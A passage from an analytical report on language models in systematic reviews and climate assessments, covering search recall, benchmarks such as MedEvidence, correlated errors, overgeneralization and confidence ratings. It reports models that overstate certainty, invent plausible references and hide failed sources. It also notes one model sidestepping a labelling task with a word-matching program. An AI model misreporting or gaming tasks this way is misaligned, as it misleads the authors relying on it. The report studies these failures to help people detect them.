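Nobody knows the true number of relevant studies, so all of these recall figures are somewhat too high. Lau and Golder divided by the number of papers that either search had found. Comparing two searches that work differently can give an estimate of how many papers both missed. For breast reconstruction, the original search found 41 eligible papers and Elicit found 16, including 12 of those 41 (29%). If Elicit found the same share of all eligible papers, the total would be about 55. The two searches together found 45, so both may have missed about ten. This estimate is rough because the numbers are small, and it may be too low because two searches often miss the same papers.

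### The evidence that models can miss less than people

The best counterevidence comes from otto-SR, which a team led by Christian Cao at the University of Toronto built to automate parts of a systematic review. Cao, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, first tested it on 32,357 records from five reviews, using the original reviewers' final decisions as the reference standard. It correctly included 96.7% of the relevant records, against 81.7% for graduate-level researchers who did the same task. It also correctly rejected 97.9% of the irrelevant records, close to the researchers' 98.1%.

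The team then used otto-SR to redo and update the main analyses in a full issue of Cochrane reviews (12 reviews, 146,276 records). It wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review and found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. Two people checked every discrepancy. With the new set of studies, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost its significant result. Cochrane's methods are among the most careful in medicine, so this suggests that missing studies can change the conclusions of even a good human review.

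It is less clear how much of this carries over to searching. The abstract from June 2025, which Price (2025) reproduced in *Research Article (preprint)*, described a workflow "from initial search to analysis". The revised abstract names screening, data extraction and judging the risk of bias as automated tasks, but not searching. The results therefore show that a model can screen a large set of records very well once someone has assembled it.

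The comparison with people may overstate otto-SR's advantage. The researchers' recall of 81.7% was lower than the 86.6% that individuals achieved in the abstract-screening trial, although the tasks differed. A stronger human team would have narrowed the gap. Otto-SR was also updating the reviews, so some of the 50 extra studies may have been published after the original searches, which could not have found them. If it wrongly kept 2.1% of irrelevant records, as in the first test, it would have passed on about 3,000 of them across the 12 reviews, so the human check was a substantial part of the method.

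A conference version, *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, claims "superhuman performance" and says two days' work replaced 12 work-years. The revised abstract claims only high performance. *Why can't epidemiology be automated (yet)?* points out that the 12 work-years assume one year per review, so nobody measured the time saved. UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR* says its librarian author could not assess the system in July 2025 for lack of access, and the page still describes it as unreleased in 2026.

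*Using large language models to directly screen electronic databases* skipped the search query and had a GPT model read every title and abstract in a set of articles to pick out randomized trials. The model missed none, while the standard Cochrane search filter missed one and let in many more irrelevant articles. Recognizing a trial is easier than judging whether a study bears on a question, and Adam's review found a median recall of 98% for tools that classify study designs. But the experiment suggests a remedy for the largest loss in Lau and Golder's test, because no record has to fall below a cut-off if a model can read them all.

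### When an incomplete search becomes a dishonest one

Every literature search misses something, including searches for Cochrane reviews. A model that runs an incomplete search is still honest if it tells the reader roughly what the search covered. An author who reads "searched Semantic Scholar on 3 March, screened the top 500 results, could not open 17 papers" knows to try another index and fetch the 17 papers. If the model instead begins its draft with "a comprehensive review of the literature shows", the author has no reason to do either. This is an honesty failure because it misleads the author about how thorough the search was.

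Some products omit this information by design. Chowdhary complains that tools such as Elicit and Consensus prevent users from knowing whether key studies were omitted. That is a little unfair to Elicit, at least in its review mode, which gives users a spreadsheet showing how each of the 500 records fared against each criterion. But the spreadsheet leaves out the papers ranked 501st and below, where most of the losses occurred.

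A long list of references can also make a search look thorough. *GIScholarBench* (2026) gave models papers in geographic information science and asked for related citations. Claude named at least one correct work for more than 96% of the papers, but no model got more than 55% of a 20-item list right. The models kept adding plausible entries after they had run out of ones they could reliably recall. Stopping at eight entries would have given an assessment author a better idea of where the model's knowledge ended.

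An agent could also hit an obstacle, such as a paywall, an unreadable scan or a database that stopped responding, and leave it out of its report. Suppose an agent has to compare 40 studies of flood damage and can open only 28. If the other 12 come mostly from journals that its operator does not subscribe to, the comparison may be skewed, and even a well-written report would not reveal it. An author can ask the agent to list every source it could not open and every query that failed. That list may also be incomplete, so the author should check it against the software's own log if there is one.

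*Patient-Specific Implant Design*, a review of AI in the design of medical implants, is an example of fuller disclosure. AI systems did the screening, data extraction and appraisal. The protocol was in place before the search began, and the review dates every later change to it and publishes the records that its rules excluded. Two models from different vendors screened independently, and a record stayed in if either model kept it. If each model missed 10% of relevant studies and their mistakes were unrelated, the pair would miss 1%. Models often make the same mistakes, so the real figure would probably be higher, but readers can check the excluded records for studies that should have been included.

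## Disagreement presented as consensus

Suppose a search finds all ten papers on whether warming has reduced maize yields in a region. Eight of them analyse the same government dataset and find a decline. The other two use separately collected datasets and find no decline. A model that counts papers will report 80% agreement. But because those eight share a dataset, there are only three independent lines of evidence, and only one shows a decline.

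Counting also distorts the estimated effect. Suppose the government data imply a 3% decline and the other two studies imply no change, each with a standard error of 1 percentage point.

| Method | Share finding a decline | Average decline (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Treat ten papers as independent | 80% | 2.4% (1.8 to 3.0) |
| Treat three datasets as independent | 33% | 1.0% (−0.1 to 2.1) |

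An IPCC author who saw only the first row might reasonably call the evidence robust and the agreement high, but the second row would not justify either rating.

Eight papers on one dataset can still be worth slightly more than one, because different statistical methods test whether the result depends on the method. A standard formula for the effective number of studies is *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the number of papers and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. If *ρ* is 0.9, eight papers are worth about 1.1 independent ones; if 0.5, about 1.8. A model that reads only abstracts may be unable to detect the overlap, since authors often name their data source only in the methods section.

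### Other ways to lose a disagreement

A model can also hide disagreement by averaging over conditions. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano et al., 2025) reproduces part of a Cochrane review in which two trials compared the cholera vaccine Shanchol with a placebo. The vaccine cut cases by 76% in one trial and 45% in the other. The pooled figure, 64%, matches neither trial. The review also reports an *I*² of 95%, meaning that an estimated 95% of the variation between the trials reflects real differences instead of chance. A summary that kept only the 64% would be accurate, but a health ministry could not tell from it that protection might be much lower in its own country.

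Software can report this variation routinely, but someone still has to include it in the text. *AutoSynthesis* (2026) describes an agent that carries out a whole meta-analysis. In a demonstration on studies of persuasion, the agent found a small average effect with an *I*² of 88.3%, then compared the effect across types of study.

Models may also take a paper's claims at face value. If three small uncontrolled studies report a benefit and one large randomized trial does not, a model that repeats each abstract's conclusion will describe the evidence as mostly favourable. Some of the claims may not be the paper's own results. The models tested in *On the Use of Large Language Models for Qualitative Synthesis* (2025) did not keep to what the primary studies had found. When the researchers told them to keep to those findings, their answers became much shorter and still were not always based on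 them.

Finally, a short summary has to leave something out, and a model may cut the one study that complicates the main result.

### MedEvidence

Polzak and colleagues built the MedEvidence benchmark to test whether models reach the same conclusions as expert reviewers when given the same studies. Because the researchers supply the studies, a poor search cannot explain a wrong answer. Three annotators turned the findings of 100 Cochrane reviews into 284 questions, such as whether a vaccine makes the risk of cholera higher, lower or the same. The model chooses from five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect (the reviewers analysed the data but could not draw a conclusion) and insufficient data (there was too little to analyse). The reviews drew on 329 articles, and the models received the full text of the 114 freely available ones and the abstracts of the rest.

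Of the 24 models, DeepSeek V3 did best, matching the reviewers on 62.4% of questions, and GPT-4.1 matched them on 60.4%. All the models got the same 53 questions wrong. Models did best when the right answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when it was "uncertain effect". They rarely chose "uncertain effect" and often answered "no difference" instead. This error matters because "no difference" is a finding that could lead a guideline panel to reject a treatment.

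No model correctly answered whether daily testing of schoolchildren exposed to COVID-19 led to more or fewer infections than ten days of isolation. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference" because the only trial had found no statistically significant difference. The Cochrane reviewers called the effect uncertain. Many schools were missing staff test data, and the range of plausible effects was wide. DeepSeek V3 mentioned neither problem, and it relied on a result for infections with symptoms although the question was about all infections.

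Accuracy rose with the certainty the reviewers had assigned to the evidence. It also depended on how many of the studies agreed with the review. DeepSeek V3 was right 92.5% of the time when every study pointed to the review's answer, and 41.2% of the time when none did.

This comparison is partly circular. Polzak and colleagues used DeepSeek V3 itself to decide whether each study agreed, by giving it only that study and asking it the question. For a question with a single study, agreement and accuracy are therefore almost the same measurement. No model reached 60% on the single-study questions, so conflict between studies was not the only difficulty.

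The researchers also prompted models to summarize each study's design and population and grade its evidence before answering. This helped the weakest models, but DeepSeek V3's performance dropped by nearly 20%. Extra medical training did not help, and *MedMeta* (2026) likewise found that supplying the studies improved conclusions more than medical training did.

In the version presented at the ICLR conference, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2026) added a 25th model and a comparison with clinicians working under time limits. The best clinician beat every model but scored below 75%. Matching a review exactly is hard even for trained clinicians, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible readings.

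Two examples in that version are harder to defend. In the first, one study of early HIV treatment found no significant difference in the risk of a dangerous inflammatory reaction, and another found a higher risk. The model noted both and answered "higher". The reviewers were uncertain, because few patients had the reaction and the people diagnosing it knew which treatment each patient had received. In the second, three trials compared two ways for untrained bystanders to perform CPR. No trial on its own found a significant difference in survival, so the model answered "no difference". When the reviewers pooled the trials, they found that continuous chest compression improved survival by 21% (95% interval 1% to 46%).

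### Results with newer models

The models in MedEvidence are old, and the evidence on their successors is mixed. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025) found that GPT-5 beat the much smaller GPT-4o-mini by only 2% to 6% on questions about systematic reviews. Both were weaker at detecting discrepancies and classifying the quality of evidence than at other tasks.

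*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) is more encouraging. When appraising papers on microbes and cancer, GPT-5 models came closest to the experts' judgements, while Gemini models were more lenient. Current models may therefore be able to spot a weak study when that is their only task, even if they overlook its weaknesses when writing a summary. An author could have a model appraise each paper separately before summarizing the evidence, although the similar prompt in MedEvidence did not help the best of the older models.

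*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test with 2026 models, and its task is harder. Agents searched the web and wrote a one-paragraph conclusion for each of 268 questions from recent Cochrane reviews. In the main version, software blocked the reviews and anything published after them so that agents could not copy the answer. A language model then split each conclusion into single facts and compared them with the review. The score is F1, which penalizes both omissions and errors, as in the data extraction test.

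OpenAI's o3-deep-research scored highest in the original test, at 0.337. In a September 2026 update with 185 reviews, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411, while six other recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, scored between 0.299 and 0.324. The reviewers' own conclusions scored 0.95, but that amounts to comparing a text with itself, and nobody has measured what a second team of experts would score.

In the original test, 44.8% to 84.0% of conclusions contradicted the review at least once, depending on the system. These rates are high partly because some conclusions were very long. GPT-5.1, which had the highest rate, wrote about 54 facts per conclusion, and only about 4% of those facts contradicted the review. Some contradictions were serious, though, such as when a system presented a null or uncertain result as a benefit.

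The agents also left out between 55% and 85% of the reviewers' facts. Lack of space cannot be the main reason, because the reviewers' conclusions contained only 10 or 11 facts on average, and GPT-5.1 missed more than half of them while writing five times as many facts as the reviewers. Jung and colleagues read 20 of the agents' logs and found mistakes in combining the evidence in 18 and mistakes in finding or choosing sources in 6, so poor searching does not explain most of the failures either. An assessment author who supplies a complete set of papers would prevent only the mistakes in finding or choosing sources.

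### What tests of conflicting documents leave out

Several other benchmarks give models conflicting documents, but as Polzak and colleagues point out, most pose a different problem from the one an assessment author faces. Two sound studies of crop yields can disagree without either being wrong, and the author has to explain why. ClashEval sets a single document with altered figures against what the model learned in training. ConflictBank and KNOT use short factual questions based on Wikipedia. A model can do well on such tests by working out which statement to believe.

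ConflictingQA pairs 238 contentious questions with web pages that argue for each side. Because the questions have no definitive answers, it can show which arguments sway a model but not whether the model reached the right conclusion. MedEvidence is more useful to a panel because it has an expert answer for each question, although the models tested on it are older.

### When several models agree

An author who distrusts one model might ask three and accept what they agree on. This works well only if the models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random choices among the three wrong options. Among 349 models in a second collection, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate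 models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so people would probably exceed the random rate too, but an author comparing models could still mistake a shared error for confirmation.

Suppose two models are each wrong on 20% of four-option questions. If their errors were independent and random, about 1 in 49 of their shared answers would be wrong. Now suppose they are both wrong on 12% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 60% of those. About 1 in 11 of their shared answers would then be wrong. Agreement would still be evidence that an answer is right, but much weaker evidence.

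*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even stronger overlap. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4%. The comparison is slightly unfair to voting, because nobody knows which model is best until the answers are marked. Still, the results suggest that an author should look at a dissenting answer before discarding it.

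Assessment work mostly involves open-ended writing, where similarity is harder to measure. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and used embeddings to compare the meaning of the responses. Responses from different models had an average similarity of 71% to 82%. The researchers warn that combining models may not bring real diversity.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, showed that much of this similarity comes from answering the same request. Even pairs of responses that expressed different ideas typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8, a level the original paper had treated as a sign of convergence. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remained. Neither team compared the models with people.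 Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt made responses more varied.

The multiple-choice results are therefore the better reason for caution. If three models report "broad agreement" in the maize literature, they may all have counted the same eight papers. An assessment author would learn more by checking where those papers got their data.

### Making a settled finding look disputed

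The opposite error is false balance, in which a summary gives a weakly supported view similar standing to a well-supported one. Suppose 60 independent studies find that a glacier is shrinking and 2 do not. A model asked to "present both sides" might write one paragraph on each side, giving half the space to 3% of the studies. The two dissenting studies may deserve a mention, but readers need to know how few they are and whether their methods are sound. The IPCC's duty to report differing views covers only those with significant scientific support.

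Language models can also present a difference in conditions as a disagreement. One study may project a large weakening of the Atlantic circulation under high emissions and another a small weakening under low emissions. Both could be right, so writing that "scientists disagree about how much it will weaken" would misrepresent the studies.

Models can also overstate disagreement. In one MedEvidence case, two trials examined whether draining fluid after surgery affects the formation of lymphocysts, which are pockets of lymph fluid. DeepSeek V3 described the evidence as conflicting and answered "uncertain effect", while the Cochrane reviewers pooled the trials and found no overall difference. Such errors were probably less common in the benchmark than false certainty, since models rarely answered "uncertain effect". They could be relatively more common in climate assessment, where a user may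 press a model to take a fringe objection seriously and sycophancy may lead it to comply.

Telling a model to include every dissenting study would reduce false consensus but could make false balance worse. It is better to ask for a table of each study's data source, design, conditions and result. The author can then group the papers that share data, separate the studies that asked different questions, and judge how much disagreement remains.

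### Human panels and the value of deliberation

Human panels also misjudge agreement. The IPCC's guidance on uncertainty warns authors that groups tend to converge on a view once someone has expressed it, and become overconfident in it. Panels can also understate a risk by agreeing only on the part they can quantify. The IPCC's 2007 report projected 18 to 59 centimetres of sea-level rise by the end of the century, but left out the full effects of changes in ice-sheet flow because the published literature gave no basis for estimating them. The report stated this omission, but anyone who repeated only the range would have made future sea-level rise seem more certain than the authors thought it was.

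Social scientists who study the IPCC have questioned whether its consensus is purely scientific. Their work, which Buck and colleagues draw on, describes how authors and governments negotiate the official view in the Summary for Policymakers. Some of them call the result "de facto governance", because an assessment can steer research and make some policies seem more legitimate than others without anyone formally deciding that it should.

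Buck and colleagues see this political side as a reason to keep people at the centre. They argue that the IPCC exists to create a consensus that is scientifically authoritative and politically legitimate, and that AI might excel at synthesis but undermine that legitimacy. Hundreds of researchers develop a shared understanding by arguing over the evidence, and countries seldom reopen the approved summary in UN climate negotiations. A chatbot provides no such settled text, since two policymakers who ask it about melting permafrost may get different answers. Buck and colleagues also imagine interest groups using AI to produce "shadow" assessments from the same literature to contest the official one.

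If a model generated a summary identical to the one that governments approved, the science would be the same, but no government would have committed itself to the text. A delegation that disliked a sentence could dismiss it. To that extent, Buck and colleagues are right that generated text cannot replace the process.

The argument is weaker against using a model to prepare a draft that experts and governments then debate. It also does not show that negotiation between governments is always necessary. Health ministries rely on WHO guidelines, which experts deliberate over but governments do not negotiate. The claim that AI would erode the IPCC's legitimacy is a prediction. Buck and colleagues explore it through scenarios they call thought experiments, and they warn against basing decisions on untested ideas about how the public or politicians will react.

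An assessment can also be legitimate without being accurate, since delegates do not recheck the underlying studies. If a model counted eight papers based on one dataset as eight separate lines of evidence, and neither authors nor reviewers noticed, governments could approve "high agreement" in good faith. The mistake would then be harder to correct, because doing so would mean reopening an agreed text.

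## Summaries that claim more certainty than the evidence allows

A model can overstate the evidence even when it summarizes one finding that nobody disputes. Suppose a draft chapter contains this invented passage:

> In a survey of 180 farms in northern Ghana, farms with shade trees lost less maize in the 2021 drought than farms without them. This suggests that shade trees may reduce drought losses (low confidence).

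A model might shorten a hedged finding from a survey of 180 farms to "Shade trees protect maize from drought." This drops "suggests," "may" and the confidence term, and turns a past-tense result about those farms into a general claim in the present tense. It also presents an association as a cause, although farms with trees may also have had better soil. A hurried reviewer might accept the sentence because the source is real and on the right topic. In a health guideline, a reviewer who mistook such a survey for a randomized trial would start the GRADE rating at high instead of low.

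### How often models broaden a result

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. The source texts were 200 abstracts, half from general science journals such as *Nature* and half from medical journals such as *The Lancet*, and 100 full medical articles. They classed a conclusion as generalized if it did at least one of three things:

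- described a whole category without a quantifier, as in "parental warmth is protective" (linguists call this a generic);
- reported a result in the present tense;
- recommended an action.

Across all the abstracts, the odds of a generalized conclusion were twice as high in the models' summaries as in the originals. The table gives the results for the six newer models on the 100 medical abstracts. The last column gives the results when the prompt included an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

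| Text | Generalized, simple request | Generalized, request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

The paper's best-known finding is that three of these models overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases. That range comes from subtracting the 20 original abstracts from such counts. The differences for the Claude models were not statistically significant, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet's count was twice that of the abstracts. Most of the newer models did worse than the older ones. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that human raters reward confident, widely applicable answers during training.

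Asking for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion overall, and raised them for every model tested this way except Claude. The researchers suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may make it more likely, as telling people not to think of something can bring it to mind, but they did not test this. Telling models to work step by step made no significant difference. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds by 76%, but many chat services do not let users change it.

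Peters and Chin-Yee also had expert summaries of the full articles from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. An odds ratio can sound larger than the gap it describes. If 40% of the experts' summaries contained a generalized conclusion, a ratio of 4.85 would put the models at about 76%, less than twice as many. The experts were also writing for other experts, and a university press office might exaggerate more.

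Some of these changes matter much more than others. One trial found that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option", leaving out the dose and the duration. Another paper reported that women with a history of diabetes in pregnancy had a lower risk of type 2 diabetes for each healthy factor in their lives. ChatGPT-4o wrote that each healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk", which turns an association into a cause. The scoring had no category for causal claims, so it recorded this only as a change of tense. It also counted a summary as generalized when DeepSeek merely changed "was associated with" to "is associated with".

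The study compared only wording and did not assess whether broader claims were justified. Assessment authors have to generalize, because a finding about crop yields is of little use if it covers only the farms in the original studies. But they should generalize after weighing many studies, and if a model has already generalized each study separately, its summaries hide how narrow the evidence was.

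Using the original text as the standard also misses any exaggeration in that text. The abstract of a drug trial may play down a disappointing main result and emphasize a more favourable secondary one, a practice known as spin. A model that repeated the abstract faithfully would score well on this test but pass the spin on to a guideline panel. The models in the MedEvidence benchmark showed little scepticism towards weak studies, which suggests that they would often miss spin.

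### Evidence from newer models and a real draft

A follow-up tested how newer models rate general claims rather than how they write them. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed 18 research conclusions to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate degrees, mostly in psychology and biomedicine. They also collected 50 sets of ratings each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each conclusion appeared as a generic ("statins reduce the risk"), in the past tense or with a hedge. Laypeople judged the generics more credible and more widely applicable than most scientists did, and the models rated them even higher, although the researchers had predicted that laypeople would give the highest ratings.

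A scientist may therefore write "statins reduce the risk" with a particular group of patients in mind, and a health minister may read it as applying to nearly everyone. A model that treats this generic statement as equivalent to a stronger claim could make the misunderstanding worse when it rewrites the sentence. The ratings do not prove that it would, because rating a sentence and writing one are different tasks.

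Published papers may already contain less hedging. *SciZoom* (2026) found that hedging language in abstracts on machine learning and language processing fell by 22.8% after language models came into use, while assertive language stayed stable. Formulaic phrases became 4 to 10 times as common, which suggests AI-assisted writing. Other changes in the field could also explain these shifts, and the study did not cover climate science or medicine. If hedging fell in those fields too, an assessment author could summarize an abstract faithfully and still pass on more certainty than the researchers intended.

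The drafting trial on the Atlantic circulation gives the closest look at an assessment. According to Buck and colleagues, the assistant wrote in its draft that there was "full scientific consensus" that the circulation is weakening. The scientists contradicted this and added measurements of heat exchange and ocean properties that suggest a more stable circulation. They also lowered the confidence level from medium to low for the claim that humans have caused a weakening. Buck and colleagues call these the two most consequential corrections to the draft.

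The final text reportedly retained 93.9% of the draft's sentences, but a sentence counted as retained if its theme survived in any form. Even a sentence whose confidence level dropped from medium to low could count, so the figure does not measure how well the assistant judged certainty.

### What lost qualifiers cost the reader

Someone's stated probabilities are *calibrated* if they match how often the statements turn out to be true. For example, about 70% of the statements given a 70% probability should be true.

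Suppose an assessment contains ten statements, each with a 70% probability of being true, and correctly labels each one "likely", which in IPCC usage means 66–100%. A model then rewrites all ten as plain facts. A reader will expect all ten to be true, but on average only seven will be. If the statements are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%.

The Brier score, the squared gap between confidence and outcome, measures the damage. A reader who believes each statement at 70% has an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. A reader who is certain of all ten has a penalty of 0 on each of the seven true statements and 1 on each of the three false ones, for an average of 0.30. The damage grows when a decision depends on several statements. If a flood plan depends on three of them, the chance that all three are true is about 34%, although the rewritten text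 presents them as settled.

IPCC confidence levels have no percentages attached, so people can only check whether "high confidence" findings turn out true more often than "medium confidence" ones.

### Recovering the IPCC's confidence levels

In *ClimateX* (2023), Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth tested whether language models can tell how confident the IPCC's authors were. They collected 8,094 sentences from the Sixth Assessment Report that end with a confidence level, hid the level, and asked models to choose between low, medium, high and very high. On 300 test sentences, GPT-4 was right 44.3% of the time, or 47.0% after seeing four examples. Random guessing would score 25%, and three educated non-experts scored about 36%.

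Some of the models' success probably came from memorization. Working Group I's report appeared before GPT-3.5's training data ended, and the models distinguished confidence levels about twice as well in that report as in the two later ones. The reports cover different subjects, which might also explain part of the gap.

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, repeated the test with newer models. Of these, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best without search, at 48.7%, barely above GPT-4's best score two years earlier. They also trained a far smaller model on the other ClimateX sentences, and it reached 53.7%. More reasoning did not reliably help. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 41.7% with no reasoning, 45.0% with a little, 35.7% with somewhat more and 41.7% at the maximum setting. Its overconfidence also grew at first as it reasoned longer.

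With web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose to 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to evidence matters more than reasoning. But they report no step to keep the search from finding the IPCC reports, which contain the answers, so the model may have looked them up. It could not do that for new findings in the seventh assessment, which will have no published confidence levels.

In both versions of the test, models overrated statements with low or medium confidence. The scale partly explains this result. If low counts as 0 and very high as 3, a model guessing at random would average 1.5 on every kind of statement, so it would seem overconfident about the low ones and underconfident about the very high ones. The average error over all statements is more informative, and it varied widely. Llama 3 70B was too confident by 0.44 of a level, and Gemini 2.5 Pro by only 0.07.

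A more basic limitation is that the models without search saw only the sentence, whereas the IPCC's authors had read the studies. OpenAI's o3 declined to label the statements one at a time and wrote a short program that looked for words such as "suggest" and "very likely". The program was right 40.7% of the time, more often than the non-experts. Because a word-matching program can do this well, the test is a poor measure of whether a model could weigh the evidence for a new finding. Nobody has measured how well climate experts would do on the test.

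### Rating evidence with GRADE

GRADE offers a better test because its ratings come with reasons and the underlying studies. Researchers usually report how often a model and human reviewers agree, along with Cohen's kappa, which some of the citation audits also used. Its formula shows how it corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

One automated GRADE program gave the same overall rating as human evaluators for 63.2% of 115 Cochrane reviews, with a kappa of 0.44. Together, these figures imply that about 34% agreement would have occurred by chance. The program was 97% accurate on imprecision, which it judged by the number of participants, but only 73% accurate on risk of bias. Judging whether a trial's design could have distorted its result takes more interpretation than counting participants. The program is a dedicated tool, so its scores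 do not show how well a general chatbot would perform.

General-purpose models also struggle to assess risk of bias. *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* compared four models, all now old, with human reviewers. With an older rating tool, RoB 1, agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.27 for Gemini Flash 2.0 to 0.39 for DeepSeek v3. With its more elaborate successor, RoB 2, agreement ranged from 0.06 for ChatGPT o3 to 0.13 for Gemini, and none of the four results was clearly better than chance.

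Human reviewers also disagree with each other about bias. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* reports that the model's agreement with reviewers on overall risk was well above what some studies have found between two humans, but clearly below the best human results, which are around 80%. The model agreed with reviewers about as well as they agree with each other on whether a trial had properly randomized its patients.

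Some disagreement about GRADE ratings may come from choices that the model was never given. A group building an AI tool for GRADE, writing for the EBHC Conference, a meeting on evidence-based health care, says that reviewers must specify several things, including a threshold, which is the size of effect that the rating is about. Suppose a treatment prevents 10 deaths per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range of 2 to 18. The whole range supports the claim that the treatment prevents some deaths, but if the threshold is 5, the range falls on both sides of it, and reviewers might lower the rating for imprecision. A model and a panel could therefore both reason correctly and reach different ratings because they used different thresholds. The group says that AI cannot yet replace the deliberation that GRADE requires.

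### Whether a model can assign confidence

In the background paper for the IPCC's February 2026 workshops, Skea and colleagues write that AI "cannot assign confidence or likelihood ratings". They attribute this and other limits to the architecture of AI systems, and do not expect incremental improvements to overcome them. They argue that such ratings require human judgement of the quality of the evidence, an understanding of mechanisms, and expert knowledge that may not yet be in print. They also cite research showing that general models tend to be overconfident.

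Taken literally, the claim is false, since the assistant in the Atlantic trial did assign a confidence level, though the scientists thought it was the wrong one. The same background paper also lists "confidence calibration" among the tasks for which small specialized models might be relevant. Al Khourdajie makes a more limited claim, that tools *currently* cannot adequately appraise the quality of studies or weigh conflicting findings. The tests fit this claim better, since poor agreement by the models of 2025 cannot establish a permanent limit.

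The claim also runs together three questions.

Models' confidence ratings have so far matched those of assessment panels only moderately, and most of the evidence comes from older models. The tests also leave out much of what an IPCC author would use. A fairer test would give a current model all the studies behind an unpublished finding, have it choose a confidence level, and compare its choice with those of two separate author teams. The second team matters because the IPCC's guidance allows different teams to choose different levels for the same evidence.

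Matching a panel's certainty ratings is a good goal for a model only if those ratings are usually right. Likelihood statements can eventually be scored, but the outcome of a projection for 2100 will come too late to help anyone judge today's authors. Researchers could assess confidence levels by checking how often later reports kept, strengthened or reversed earlier findings. Lacombe and colleagues suggest studying how the ratings change as new evidence arrives. However, later authors work within the same institution and may share their predecessors' assumptions. If panels are too confident about some subjects, a model trained to copy their ratings would learn the same overconfidence and score well for it.

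Governments can take a confidence level as a sign that particular experts have considered the evidence and will defend their conclusion. Authors have to answer reviewers who dispute a rating, and a model cannot take responsibility in that way. This is a reason for people to make the final decision even if models became better calibrated than panels. A panel could still use a model's rating as a second opinion, but authors would need to record their own rating first, because seeing the model's could anchor them.

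Skea and colleagues' point about unpublished expert knowledge is a less convincing reason to exclude models. Experts may well know things that are not yet in the literature, such as why a particular instrument gives unreliable readings. But the IPCC also wants a traceable account of the evidence for each finding. If a rating depends on knowledge that is not in the chapter, outside readers cannot check it any better than they could check a model's rating.

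### When hedging hides a firm finding

A summary can also misreport certainty by understating it. The IPCC concluded in 2021 that it is unequivocal that human influence has warmed the climate. A model that writes "some evidence suggests that human activity may have contributed to warming" makes this settled finding sound doubtful.

Hedging every statement can mislead readers as badly as leaving hedges out. Suppose a model puts "may" in front of ten statements that are each 99% probable. A reader who takes "may" to mean about 50% expects five of them to be true, when almost all of them are. The reader's average Brier penalty rises from about 0.01 to 0.25. If the model also puts "may" in front of weak findings, the reader can't tell them from the strong ones.

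Calibrated confidence labels can still overstate the certainty of weak findings. If 70% of an assessment's statements are true, a model that labels every statement 70% probable is perfectly calibrated, but its labels don't help a government decide which findings to act on. The labels also need to separate firm findings from weak ones.

Current models hedge even about things they can judge correctly, at least when the question is whether anyone has studied a topic. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) took 40 research questions from newly accepted conference papers that the models could not have seen. When asked for a yes-or-no verdict, GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied. In ordinary answers, it stated this plainly for only 8%, and usually described related work as having already answered most of the question. All six leading systems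 showed a gap between the two rates, ranging from 30 to 90 percentage points. Among 22 models given the same papers, the more capable ones judged more accurately but tended to have larger gaps.

The hedging was one-sided. When earlier work had answered a question and the model had the paper, the model said so plainly 88% to 100% of the time. The hedged answers also contained overstatements. On the 40 new questions, models claimed 43 times that a cited paper nearly or fully answered the question, and 34 of those claims were wrong. When the models checked the papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong claims.

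The experiment was about novelty in computer science, so it does not show how often models hedge a well-supported climate finding. But it is directly relevant to the knowledge gaps that assessments identify. If a model describes an unstudied question about permafrost as "partly addressed", an author may leave it off the list of gaps, and funders may overlook it.

Zyskind reduced the problem by building the answer from the model's separate verdict and separate checks of the cited papers. This raised Astra's share of plain statements from 8% to 95%. Telling the models to begin with their verdict helped much less. When all six systems had the same papers, it raised the share from 52% to 63%, because the sentences that followed still made the question sound partly answered.

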